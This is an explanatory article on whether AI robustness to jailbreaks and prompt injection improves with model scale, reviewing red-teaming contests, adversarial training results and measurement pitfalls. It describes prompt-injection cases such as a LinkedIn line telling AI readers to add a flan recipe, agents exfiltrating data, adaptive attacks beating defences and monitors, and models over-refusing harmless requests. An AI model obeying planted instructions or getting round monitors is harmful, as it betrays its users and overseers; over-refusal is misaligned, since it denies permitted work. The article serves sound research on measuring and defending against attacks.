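# Could Adversarial Collaboration and Preregistration Settle Whether AI Robustness Improves with Scale?

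## What is the dispute, and what methods might settle it?

Adversarial robustness is how well an AI model, or a system built around one, keeps to its intended behaviour when someone is trying to make it fail. Researchers disagree about whether robustness improves as models become larger and more capable. Some think a model that better understands its situation is harder to fool. Others think robustness comes mainly from deliberate defensive work, and that better AI also helps attackers. Experiments have not yet settled the question, partly because researchers test different models, count attacks differently and mean different things by "scale". Psychologists and other scientists have developed methods for such disagreements, including joint studies by opponents, forecasts that both sides record in advance, and research plans that authors publish or submit for review before collecting data.

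### Basic concepts

In 2025 Cameron Mattis, an executive at the payments company Stripe, suspected AI tools were writing the messages he received from recruiters. He added a line to his LinkedIn profile asking any language model that read it to include a recipe for flan. According to The Daily Dot's *Can’t believe this actually works* (2025), he soon received an email from a recruiter containing the recipe.

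This was a mild case of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, against its user's wishes. The risk grows when the model is an agent, which can act through tools such as email or a web browser. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives the examples of an agent that sends out its user's private data and one that downloads and runs malicious software. The user may not notice, because most people see only the agent's final reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which, for most scenarios, an attack counted only if that reply gave no sign of it.

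A jailbreak is an input, usually from the user, that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works across many such requests. Developers' safeguards against misuse include refusal training, separate models that monitor conversations, and checks on accounts. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested.

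The usual measure of robustness is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. It means little unless researchers state what counts as an attempt. Participants in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed made 271,588 attempts. After seeing the responses, they submitted 67,634 for judging, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate is therefore about 3% per attempt or about 13% per submission.

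The measured success rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong prompt injections succeeded against this late-2025 Anthropic model 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with a hundred. If every try had the same independent 4.7% chance, an attacker with a hundred tries would succeed more than 99% of the time. The reported 63% suggests that some tasks in the test were much harder to attack than others.

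Robustness can also be measured by attack cost, which is the time, money or computing power an attacker needs to reach a stated success rate. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated how much money an attacker using its tools would spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimates for four leading models ranged from $58 to more than $14,000.

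A test of robustness also has to exclude errors the model would have made without an attack. If someone doctors a spam email and a spam filter lets it through, the doctoring may have fooled the filter, or the filter may have missed the original email too. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) therefore attacked only the examples that a model had already classified correctly, and measured the share it then got wrong.

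In adversarial training, one of the most common defences, developers attack their own model, collect its mistakes and train it to correct them. In an early report on this line of work, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) first trained each model on 2,000 ordinary examples. They then attacked it, added 200 of the attacked examples with the correct labels, trained it again and repeated the cycle. This method trains a model only against attacks its developers already have. Adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, are a harder test. Dziemian and colleagues note that recent adaptive attacks easily get past defences whose reported attack success rate was zero.

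Scale and capability are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. Scale covers a model's size (its number of parameters, the values set by training), the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it. Capability is how well the model performs tasks, which researchers usually measure with benchmark scores. Size alone is a poor guide to capability. On the task of identifying which replies people find more helpful, Howe and colleagues measured an accuracy of 67% for a model from the Qwen2.5 family with half a billion parameters, and 61% for a model from the older Pythia family more than twenty times as large. The Qwen model was trained on about sixty times as much text. Better algorithms also weaken the link between scale and capability. AISI observes that the cost of building a system of any given capability has fallen quickly over time.

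Large and small models from one family share most of their training, so comparing them mainly tests the effect of size. Comparing the leading products of several companies also reflects what each company spent on defence. The statement that robustness improves with scale can therefore be a claim about size, training, capability, or the race between attack and defence.

### The reasoning on each side

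The optimistic case is that many attacks are tricks, and people who understand what is going on fall for fewer tricks. A human assistant drafting a recruiter's email would see that the line about flan came from a stranger and that the recruiter had no use for a recipe. A model that drew the same inference would ignore the line without being trained against that particular trick. Xander Davies's team at the UK AI Security Institute tests companies' models by attacking them. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), he recalls that people once thought somewhat smarter models might understand the situation well enough that nobody could get harmful answers out of them.

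Several researchers have given similar reasons why scale might improve robustness. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, write that more capable models are better at following safety guidelines and inferring what a user intends. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) links the greater robustness of larger models in its tests to a deeper understanding of language. In computer vision, larger models and more training data also improved robustness, although Howe and colleagues report that scale alone was not a full solution there either.

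AI 2027, a 2025 scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, states the expectation most boldly. In its entry for July 2027, a company releases a model that would be very dangerous in the wrong hands but is "extremely robust to jailbreaks". Panfilov and colleagues remark that the scenario offers no empirical evidence for this. The scenario also doesn't attribute the robustness to intelligence alone. A later passage says the jailbreaks of earlier models were "hammered out", which sounds more like the result of deliberate work.

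Sceptics reply that a more capable model also gives attackers more to exploit. For example, it can take in longer inputs, and Howe and colleagues cite a class of attack that often works better against larger models for that reason. AISI also points out that if the main model understands something that a weaker monitoring model cannot follow, the whole system may become easier to attack.

High skill has not guaranteed robustness elsewhere in AI. Howe and colleagues note that systems that learned by trial and error to outperform humans have remained vulnerable to simple attacks. Some faults even get worse with size. In their early report, they mention that larger models were wrong more often than smaller ones on questions about common misconceptions.

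Attackers can use AI as well. Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable models are better at attacking other models, but that attacks succeed much less often once the target is more capable than the attacker. Both sides can cite this result, because its implications depend on the attacker. Each new generation of models should be harder for a human working alone to break, since human abilities stay roughly constant, but not for an attacker who can use a model as capable as the target.

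Davies's experience gives a further reason for doubt. The team needed about 10 minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another that came out six months later. Davies credits the improvement to companies' targeted investment in separate monitoring models and extra training, and says that greater intelligence has not yet been the main driver. Attackers also improved during the same two years, as the team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress. AISI likewise writes that it has seen no strong evidence that more capable systems resist attacks better even without extra safeguards, though one might have expected them to.

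These are observations of commercial products, not controlled experiments. The products differ in both capability and defensive spending, and outsiders can rarely measure the spending. The two explanations can also both be true. Defensive training may work better on larger models, as Howe and colleagues found in some respects, in which case a company would get more robustness from the same effort as its models grew.

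### What depends on the answer

Attacks still succeed against current models. In a public contest that the security firm Gray Swan held in November 2026, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, according to the firm's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The rate ranged from 0.3% for the most robust model to 11.4% for the least.

If robustness improves partly as a by-product of capability, some of this problem will shrink without special effort. In their early report, Howe and colleagues present this as a question of where to send researchers, because some robustness problems may need new algorithms while sufficient scale may solve others "by default". If robustness does not improve with capability, defensive work has to grow as models become more capable, because a successful attack on a more capable model can do more harm. Overestimating the benefit of scale would leave dangerous systems poorly defended,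 while underestimating it would tie up scarce researchers on a problem that was already going away.

The answer matters most for developers who invest little in safety. As the cost of a given level of capability falls, more companies can reach it. If robustness improved with capability, these later companies' models would be hard to misuse even if the companies had made no effort to protect them. If it does not, each developer has to build its own defences, and an attacker can choose a developer that hasn't. FAR.AI argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that security across the industry depends on the least secure leading model an attacker can access. Under the sceptical view, strong safeguards at two or three companies therefore mainly delay misuse. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", a period in which governments and others can prepare before a dangerous capability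 becomes widely available.

### Four methods for settling disagreements

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers with opposing views design, run and publish a study together. The Adversarial Collaboration Project, a programme at the University of Pennsylvania, credits the idea to Daniel Kahneman and describes three steps. Each side first states the other's position in terms the other accepts as fair. The two then design a test that both agree, before seeing any results, could change their minds. Finally, they publish the results jointly, whoever turns out to be right. Many collaborations add an arbiter, a neutral person who settles disputes over the design and often runs the analysis. The procedure guards against tests that favour the side that designed them, which can happen without any bad faith. Each side would probably get the answer it expected if, for example, an optimist tried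 only well-known attacks, against which developers have already trained their newest models, or a sceptic allowed attackers unlimited tries.

A conditional forecast is a probability for one event given that another event does or does not happen. Suppose two people forecast whether experts will need more than 20 hours to find a universal jailbreak for some future, more capable model. In this invented example, an optimist might put the chance at 80% if the developer adds new safeguards and 65% if it adds none, while a sceptic says 75% and 10%. They nearly agree about a model with new safeguards but disagree sharply about one without. The model without new safeguards is therefore the one worth testing, because the result would bring their beliefs closer together. A question like this is called a crux. Writing forecasts down also prevents people from forgetting or reinterpreting them. The expectation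 that Davies recalls comes with no names, dates or probabilities, so nobody can score it. AI 2027 gives a date, but no threshold for "extremely robust".

Preregistration means publishing a time-stamped plan of a study's hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting the data. It guards against flexible analysis, in which researchers try several reasonable ways of handling their data and report the one that gives the clearest or most welcome result. Robustness research leaves a lot of room for this. Howe and colleagues, who reported all their tasks, found that larger models were often harder to attack when classifying film reviews, but easier to attack over part of the size range when classifying spam. A researcher who picked one task after seeing the results could support either side. Decisions about outliers matter too. Panfilov and colleagues disclosed that they left four early models,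 all unusually robust for their capability, out of one of their trend lines. A preregistered plan would fix the tasks, the number of tries and the rules for excluding models before anyone knew which side each choice favoured.

A Registered Report is a journal article whose plan is peer reviewed before the results exist. If the reviewers approve the plan, the journal accepts the article in principle and commits to publishing it whatever the results, provided the authors follow the plan. Reviewers can also correct a weak design before the study is run. The format addresses the problem of unpublished null results, which come from studies that look for an effect and find none. Journals and authors tend to prefer striking trends to null results, so the published record overstates how often effects occur. That bias would favour one side of this dispute, because many sceptics expect a null result,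 in which larger models are no harder to attack than smaller ones.

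## What exactly is claimed when people say robustness improves with scale?

People who say that robustness improves with scale may be making any of four claims. The size claim is that larger models are harder to attack than smaller ones trained the same way. The training claim is that larger models gain more robustness from the same adversarial training. The capability claim is that, among the models companies release, the more capable ones are harder to attack. The race claim is that defences improve at least as fast as attacks. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

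### Success rate, cost and slope

Let N be a model's size in parameters, and let B be the attack budget, meaning the attempts, hours, money or computing power that the attacker may spend. S(N, B) is then the attack success rate against a model of size N at that budget. For a chosen success rate s, such as 50%, the attack cost is:

C(N, s) = the smallest B for which S(N, B) is at least s

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, borrow this idea from older computer security, where a system's "work factor" is the computing effort an attacker must spend to break it. They point out that if an attacker has ten attempts, a model that breaks on the first and a model that breaks on the tenth both have a 100% attack success rate.

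The choice of budget can also change which model looks more robust. Howe and colleagues describe attack success with a curve in which the odds (successes divided by failures) grow as a power of the budget:

S / (1 − S) = k × Bᵃ

Here k reflects how easy the model is to attack on a small budget, and a reflects how much a larger budget helps. Suppose a small model has k = 0.01 and a = 1, while a large one has k = 0.1 and a = 0.5. At a budget of 10 units, attacks succeed 9% of the time against the small model and 24% against the large one. At 100 units both rates are 50%. At 1,000 units they are 91% and 76%. Two sound studies could therefore disagree about which model is more robust if they used different budgets. Ehghaghi and colleagues saw this kind of reversal when they compared a real model with a version of it that had extra safety training. Under one attack, the extra training helped only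 when the attacker's budget exceeded a certain amount.

To describe a trend across sizes, a researcher can compare the growth in attack cost with the growth in size:

slope = log(C₂ / C₁) ÷ log(N₂ / N₁)

A slope of 0 means size makes no difference, and a slope of 1 means doubling the size doubles the effort needed for an attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared two Qwen2.5 models, one about 15 times the size of the other. The larger model took 20 times as much effort to attack with a high-effort method but only 2.8 times as much with a low-effort one, which gives slopes of about 1.1 and 0.4.

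These slopes arise partly because larger models take more computing power to run. An attack on a larger model therefore uses more computing power even if it succeeds after the same number of attempts. Howe and colleagues correct for this by dividing the computing power spent on the attack by the computing power spent on the model's original training. The corrected figure is better for finding out whether larger models are harder to fool, while the uncorrected figure is the right one for an attacker who has to pay for the computing power.

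### The size claim and the training claim

To test the size claim, a researcher varies the number of parameters and holds everything else fixed, including the training text, the later fine-tuning, the attack, the budget and the definition of success. If the claim is right, the attack's success rate falls as size rises. A flat or rising rate would refute it. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a result of this kind for three sizes of reward model, which scores other models' answers. One attack succeeded more often as size increased, and the middle-sized model was generally the most robust. This refutes the claim that larger models are always harder to attack, but not that they usually are. A testable version of the claim must specify the tasks and how many of them must show the trend.

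Holding everything else fixed is difficult with models that other people trained. Howe and colleagues estimate that the smallest Qwen2.5 model was trained on 18 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the larger ones on about 10.5 trillion. Safety training is a bigger complication. In their tests, robustness rose steadily with size among Qwen2.5 models that already had safety training, but models without it showed no reliable trend. They think this is because larger models learn more from safety training. If so, the steady rise supports the training claim rather than the size claim.

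To test the training claim, a researcher gives models of different sizes the same adversarial training and measures how far the success rate falls:

gain(N) = S(N, B) before the training − S(N, B) after it

The claim is that this gain grows with model size. An equal or smaller gain for larger models would refute it. The invented results below refute the size claim but support the training claim.

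| Model size | Success rate before adversarial training | Success rate after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| 10 billion parameters | 64% | 25% | 39 points |
| 100 billion parameters | 61% | 10% | 51 points |

Before adversarial training, the largest model is no harder to attack than the smallest, but afterwards it is much harder. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) reports a partly similar pattern in models that search through documents, whose robustness followed a regular trend with scale only after adversarial training.

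"The same adversarial training" can mean the same number of examples or the same amount of computing power. If each model in the table learned from 1,000 examples, the largest used roughly 100 times as much computing power as the smallest. With only the smallest model's computing power, it would have seen about 10 examples, and its advantage might have disappeared. Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer examples but more computing power to reach the same robustness, so the training claim held when the number of examples was equal but not when computing power was.

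"Gain" is ambiguous too. A fall in attack success rate from 60% to 30% is three times as large in percentage points as a fall from 20% to 10%, but both halve the rate. Researchers should choose the measure in advance, because a model that starts out more vulnerable has more points to lose.

### The capability claim

In its simplest form, the capability claim is that models with higher benchmark scores have lower attack success rates. It would be false if a broad sample of models showed no such correlation, or the opposite one. The claim compares finished products, which differ in maker, age, training methods and safeguards as well as benchmark scores. The researcher can hold fixed only the attackers, the harmful requests and the budget.

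Because companies also differ in what they spend on defence, the claim could be true even if capability itself contributed nothing.

The comparison can also be unfair to capable models. Panfilov and colleagues cite earlier work in which weak models often failed to produce harmful answers because they weren't good enough at the task. A test that counts these failures as robustness overstates how well weak models resist attacks. Attack success rates might then rise with capability even if more capable models were better at recognising attacks.

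### The race claim

The race claim is about change over time. Models, safeguards and attackers all change, and the researcher holds fixed only what counts as a successful attack. A rise in attack cost matters less if attackers also have more to spend, so the test compares the two rates of growth:

change in the defenders' position = (C₂ / C₁) ÷ (R₂ / R₁)

R is the attackers' effective resources, which include their number, skill, money and tools. A result above 1 means defence improved relative to attack, and a result below 1 means it worsened, which would refute the race claim for that period.

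For example, AISI broke one system in 10 minutes and another, released six months later, in about 7 hours, so the time needed to break a system rose by a factor of about 42. If attackers' effective resources grew 10-fold in the same period, breaking the newer system would take 4.2 times as large a share of them, so defence became stronger relative to attackers. If their resources grew 100-fold, it would take only 0.42 times as large a share, so defence became weaker relative to attackers even though the newer system takes about 42 times as long to break.

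Attackers' resources are much harder to measure than the time an attack takes, and the two have to be in the same units. If the experts had better tools in the second test, they achieved more per hour than before, so the factor of 42 understates how much stronger the defence became. Anyone who counts better tools as growth in attackers' resources has to raise the 42 accordingly to avoid counting the tools twice.

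Panfilov and colleagues put both sides of the race on one scale. They take the benchmark scores of the attacking model and its target, convert each to log odds (the logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones), and subtract the target's from the attacker's. Their median estimate across targets is:

log odds of a successful attack = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

By this formula, an attacker as capable as its target succeeds about 31% of the time. The rate falls to about 7% if the target is one unit ahead, such as when it scores 73% on the benchmark and the attacker scores 50%. The capability claim can therefore be true for a fixed attacker, while the race claim depends on how the gap between attacker and target changes over time.

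### Measurement choices that can reverse the verdict

If a company put monitoring models around its largest model but not around its smaller ones, tests of the whole systems would show robustness rising with size, even if the underlying models were equally easy to fool. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes monitoring models built by Anthropic, reports that a model with monitoring blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without it. The size and training claims are about models alone, while the race claim is about whatever attackers actually face, which is usually a whole system. A researcher testing the capability claim has to say whether the test covers the model alone or the whole system.

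The answer also depends on whether the attacks are fixed or adaptive. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences. Against two of them, the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and the adaptive attacks more than 95% of the time. If large models resist only familiar attacks, a fixed test will show a steep improvement with scale that an adaptive test won't. But in an adaptive test, a team may work harder or have better ideas against one model than another, so the models may not face equally strong attacks.

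Averages can conceal differences in the worst case. Imagine two models that each give way to 20% of single attempts. One always gives way on 20 of 100 harmful requests and never on the other 80. The other gives way one time in five on every request. After 49 attempts at each request, the attacker has succeeded on 20 requests against the first model and almost certainly on all 100 against the second. The general formula, for a chance p per attempt and K independent attempts, is:

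chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) varied how randomly a model chose its words. At most settings, an attack's success rate on a single attempt stayed near 20%, but the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with the randomness. They also criticise an earlier comparison of two attacks in which one got 392 attempts per request and the other got one.

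It can be unclear what even a single percentage averages. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports attack success rates of 8.2% for the newest of three models and 2.7% and 5.8% for the other two. These are shares of attempts, so a request that the testers attacked in several ways counts several times. Counting each request once might change the models' ranking. A test can also average over kinds of harm. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that, within one model, the attack cost was about five times as high for some kinds as for others. For an attacker who would accept any of them, the lowest cost matters more than the average.

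A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that the Llama 2 models were unusually robust partly because they refused too much, occasionally including harmless requests. If older or smaller models are robust for this reason, a test that ignores refusals of harmless requests will understate how much robustness improves with scale. It will overstate the improvement if a company monitors its largest model especially strictly. One solution is to compare systems at the same rate of refusing harmless requests. Developers can reduce this rate considerably. The guard in *Constitutional Classifiers* raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38%, while *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a later system refused 0.05% of ordinary queries.

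Researchers also have to decide which responses count as successful attacks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored the same attack in several ways. It succeeded in 96% of cases when they counted any response without a standard refusal phrase, but in 2.7% when an AI judge checked for a specific and convincing answer. For one of the three models they tested, most of the responses they reviewed only restated the request.

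A judge's errors can even create a trend that isn't there. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each system's responses. The measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more successes in one system and wrongly counts more failures as successes in the other. The same could happen with small and large models if they write differently.

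### How researchers can accept the data and still disagree

Suppose an optimist and a sceptic both accept every number in the invented table. The optimist points to the success rates after adversarial training, because the models people use have usually had some safety training. The sceptic points to the rates before it, because they show that size alone did not improve robustness. Both would predict the same result for a large model whose developer skipped the training. They disagree only about what "robustness improves with scale" means, and would stop arguing once each specified which claim they meant.

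One remaining disagreement would be about how strong a trend has to be to count. Davies, describing a public contest that AISI ran with Gray Swan, sees a positive trend, with more capable models doing a bit better. AISI's report on the contest data calls the correlation minimal, since capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the research paper on the contest, reports a "non-negligible" correlation but no consistent pattern across individual models. An optimist who says the trend exists and a sceptic who says it is too weak to rely on both have a fair case.

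Researchers also hold defences to different standards. Nasr and colleagues ask whether a well-resourced attacker can break a defence at all, and don't consider it truly secure if a cluster of computers can break it in a day. By that standard, the 10-minute system and the 7-hour system both failed. Ehghaghi and colleagues think defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, and by that standard a 42-fold increase in attack time is real progress. More precise timings would not resolve this disagreement.

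The remaining disagreement is about the future. Howe and colleagues measured how attack cost grows with D, the computing power that the defender spends on adversarial training:

slope = log(C₂ / C₁) ÷ log(D₂ / D₁)

At a slope of 1, the attacker has to double its compute whenever the defender does to keep the same success rate. At a slope of 0.5, the defender has to quadruple its compute to double the compute the attacker needs. Every slope that Howe and colleagues measured was below 1, which supports the sceptics. But the whole curve also shifted in the defender's favour as models grew. If that continued, attacking would eventually take more compute than defending. The largest model tested had about 12 billion parameters, so an optimist who expects the shift to continue and a sceptic who expects it to stop can both accept the results. Only tests on larger models could show which of them is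 right.

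## What do the measurements show so far?

### Size alone

Researchers showed in 2014 that slightly altered images could fool image classifiers, and the first work on robustness and scale used these classifiers. Larger networks and more training images made them more robust but, as Howe and colleagues recount, not robust enough. Debenedetti and colleagues (2023) and Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) reached that conclusion by fitting scaling laws, formulas that relate robustness to the computing power used for adversarial training.

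In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues found that larger language models were generally harder to attack, but they compared only three sizes. Howe and colleagues covered a much wider range, testing Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. The Pythia models suit the question best because they were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text and differ in little except size.

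The team trained the Pythia models on six classification tasks: spotting spam, judging whether a film review is positive, picking the more helpful of two replies, picking the more harmless of two replies, checking whether two passwords match, and picking the longer of two words. The Qwen2.5 models did the first four. The team attacked the models with a weak baseline and two much stronger methods, GCG and BEAST. Classification makes it easy to tell whether an attack worked, and even the smallest Pythia model could do most of the tasks. Before any attack, it classified 98% of emails correctly.

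The effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on word length. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam, and the result on helpfulness was unclear.

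The results are similarly mixed when measured by the number of steps an attack needs. Larger Pythia models consistently took more steps to break, while Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number. Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's huge training set, much of it generated by larger models, helps explain why size matters less in that family.

The steady improvement among Qwen2.5 models with safety training came from a seventh task, refusing harmful requests. Models of different sizes are harder to compare fairly on this task than on the others, because the researchers attacked only requests that a model had already refused. Before any attack, the smallest model refused 56% of the requests and the largest 98%, so small and large models faced different sets.

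*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared model sizes in a more realistic setting. It gave 19 models control of a computer's command line, set them 40 tasks such as fixing bugs and deploying software, and planted prompt injections in material the models would come across. An AI judge decided whether each attack had changed what the model did. Attacks succeeded 29.9% of the time against a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 22.0% against one with 8 billion. They also succeeded less often against the larger of two Gemma models (13.8%) than against the smaller (18.7%). The pattern reversed in the Qwen2.5 family, where attacks succeeded 20.9% of the time against the model with 14 billion parameters and 25.7% against the one with 32 billion. Each figure is based on more than 1,600 attacks, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversal.

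*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes the commercial model GPT-4.5 as at least ten times the size of GPT-4o, but finds no proportionate difference in robustness. Larger models are more robust in many of the comparisons so far, but the exceptions are too frequent for a developer to rely on size.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training has a much larger and more consistent effect on robustness than model size does. Howe and colleagues trained Pythia models of all sizes, and Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters, over repeated rounds of attack and correction. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

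The main evidence for the training claim is that larger models needed fewer examples, but this is partly because they often started ahead. Models of all sizes improved at similar rates, so the larger ones kept their lead without widening it.

Developers also need training to protect against attacks they haven't seen, and here the benefit of size varied:

| Attack used in training | Attack used in the test | Result |
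|---|---|---|
| GCG | BEAST | All sizes improved, and size gave no advantage |
| GCG | A modified version of GCG | Larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones gained more slowly or stopped improving |
| GCG | A more heavily modified version | No size resisted reliably |
| Weak baseline | GCG | Small models improved from above 95% attack success to below 75%, while large ones gained little |

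The second row supports the optimists' view, because it suggests that larger models generalize better from the same training. The third row shows that this has limits. Howe and colleagues suspect that the large models in the last row had already learned the simple things that training on the weak attack could add.

Other evidence on the training claim is sparse. *SecFid*, a benchmark of defences against prompt injection, includes two Llama models with the same defensive training, one with 8 billion parameters and the other with 70 billion. Both scored 99.3% for security. The larger model scored 47.8% without the training, so the defence clearly worked. Both scores are too close to 100% to show whether the training made one model more robust than the other, but a stronger attack might reveal a difference.

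### Attack and defence as both grow

Howe and colleagues estimated how much computing power an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time against models with different amounts of adversarial training. Their estimates gave the slopes below 1, which favour the attacker. The defender did even worse against a modified attack that the training had not covered.

The attacker probably has the advantage partly because each improvement in defence makes the next one take more compute. As a model learns to resist known attacks, its developers must search longer for new ones that work, which is why the team had to strengthen its own attacks from round to round. The defender also has to protect every input, because a single success is enough for the attacker. The slopes partly reflect the team's choice of method as well. GCG uses a lot of compute to produce training examples, and Howe and colleagues note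 that methods needing less might shift the advantage towards the defender.

Early adversarial training was nonetheless effective and took little computing power. Before it, an attack on a Pythia spam classifier succeeded half the time using 0.0001% of the computing power of the model's original training. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of that original computing power, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

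The argument that defence may win in the long run depends on moving to larger models. Take an invented example in which the slope is 0.5 at every size. A developer who spends ten times as much on adversarial training for the same model raises the attack cost by a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2. Suppose the developer also moves to a larger model, which costs five times as much to attack after any given amount of training. The attack cost then rises by a factor of 3.2 × 5, or about 16, which is more than the tenfold increase in defensive spending. In general:

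growth in attack cost = (growth in defence compute)^slope × (growth due to model size)

Defence gains on attack when this product is larger than the growth in defence compute. In the example, the larger model has to raise the compute needed for an attack by a factor of more than 3.2 on its own.

Howe and colleagues saw a shift in the defender's favour, but it is a weak basis for predictions about models hundreds of times larger. They tested each model on about 500 examples, so a 2% success rate means only about ten successes. The calculation also leaves out the resources needed to train the larger model in the first place.

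Attackers can also use better models. Panfilov and colleagues fitted a formula in which an attacking model succeeds about 31% of the time against an equally capable target, and about 72% of the time against a target one unit less capable. Attacks that break the most robust model also often work on others. Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks from their contest against every model in it. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the others. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the least robust models, worked on Opus 4.5.

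Public contests give a rough check on whether defenders have kept pace with attackers over time. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded in the spring 2025 contest, 3.2% in the one that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, and 2.8% in Gray Swan's November 2026 contest. The models were newer each time, so a nearly constant rate is consistent with the two sides keeping pace. But the scenarios changed, participants chose their own targets, and the contests defined an attempt slightly differently. These differences could easily hide a real change in either direction.

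### Thinking before answering

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which uses extra computing power each time the model runs. If this made them more robust, developers could improve robustness without training a larger model. Zaremba and colleagues (2025) suggested that it reliably does make models more robust in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, which Howe and colleagues cite.

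Contest results are less clear. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust, while longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini's robustness. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers, was no more robust than some other Gemini models that do not.

In the replay by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks succeeded 30% of the time against the reasoning version of Kimi K2 and 35% against the non-reasoning version. With 2,449 attacks on each, the gap is larger than chance would usually produce. The reasoning version was also at a slight disadvantage, because participants had designed some of the attacks against it and none against the other version. But this is only one pair of models, and they may differ in more than reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues plan to test more models with and without reasoning in their next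 contest.

### Capability among released models

The largest dataset on the capability claim comes from the contest described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Between 8 March and 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break the rules of their deployment. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants succeeded at least once against every model.

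Davies's chart of capability and robustness uses the same data as the research paper, so their agreement does not count as a replication. The chart measures capability by scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. Its R² of 0.097 means that capability accounts for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. This corresponds to a correlation of about −0.31 between capability and attack success, where −1 would mean that attack success falls in a perfect straight line as capability rises, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

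Capability and robustness are loosely related. The paper's examples include o3-mini and o4-mini, which are about equally capable but differ substantially in robustness.

A second contest gave almost the same correlation. Dziemian and colleagues report r = −0.31 between attack success and scores on GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of the same benchmark, with a p-value of 0.3. If capability and robustness were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would turn up about 30% of the time. The p-value is high mostly because the contest included few models, so the lack of statistical significance does not by itself count against the capability claim.

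The number of models, n, follows from the usual test statistic for a correlation:

t = r × √(n − 2) ÷ √(1 − r²)

With 13 models, t is −1.08, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.30. Only about 12 to 15 models would give a value that rounds to 0.3, and the paper confirms that there were 13. To find the range of correlations compatible with the data, statisticians convert r to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

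z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)], with a standard error of 1 ÷ √(n − 3)

Here z is −0.32 with a standard error of 0.32, which gives a 95% interval of −0.94 to 0.30 for z and −0.74 to 0.29 for r. The contest therefore can't rule out a strong link between capability and robustness, or no link at all. If r were −0.74, capability would account for more than half of the variation in robustness, while if r were 0.29, more capable models would be somewhat easier to attack.

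The same calculation works for the 2025 contest, if Davies's chart covers all 22 models, and for *INFUSE*, whose authors compared attack success with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge:

| Dataset | Models | Correlation between capability and attack success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 contest | 22 | −0.31 | −0.65 to 0.13 |
| 2026 contest paper | 13 | −0.31 | −0.74 to 0.29 |
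| *INFUSE* | 16 | −0.28 | −0.68 to 0.25 |

Each interval includes zero, but the three estimates are close together. Pooling them gives a correlation of about −0.30, with an interval from −0.55 to just below zero. The real uncertainty is larger, because this calculation treats all 13 models as independent. They come from only nine companies, and models from the same company share data, methods and safeguards. The best guess from these data is that more capable models have a weak tendency to be more robust, with capability explaining roughly a tenth of the differences in robustness between models.

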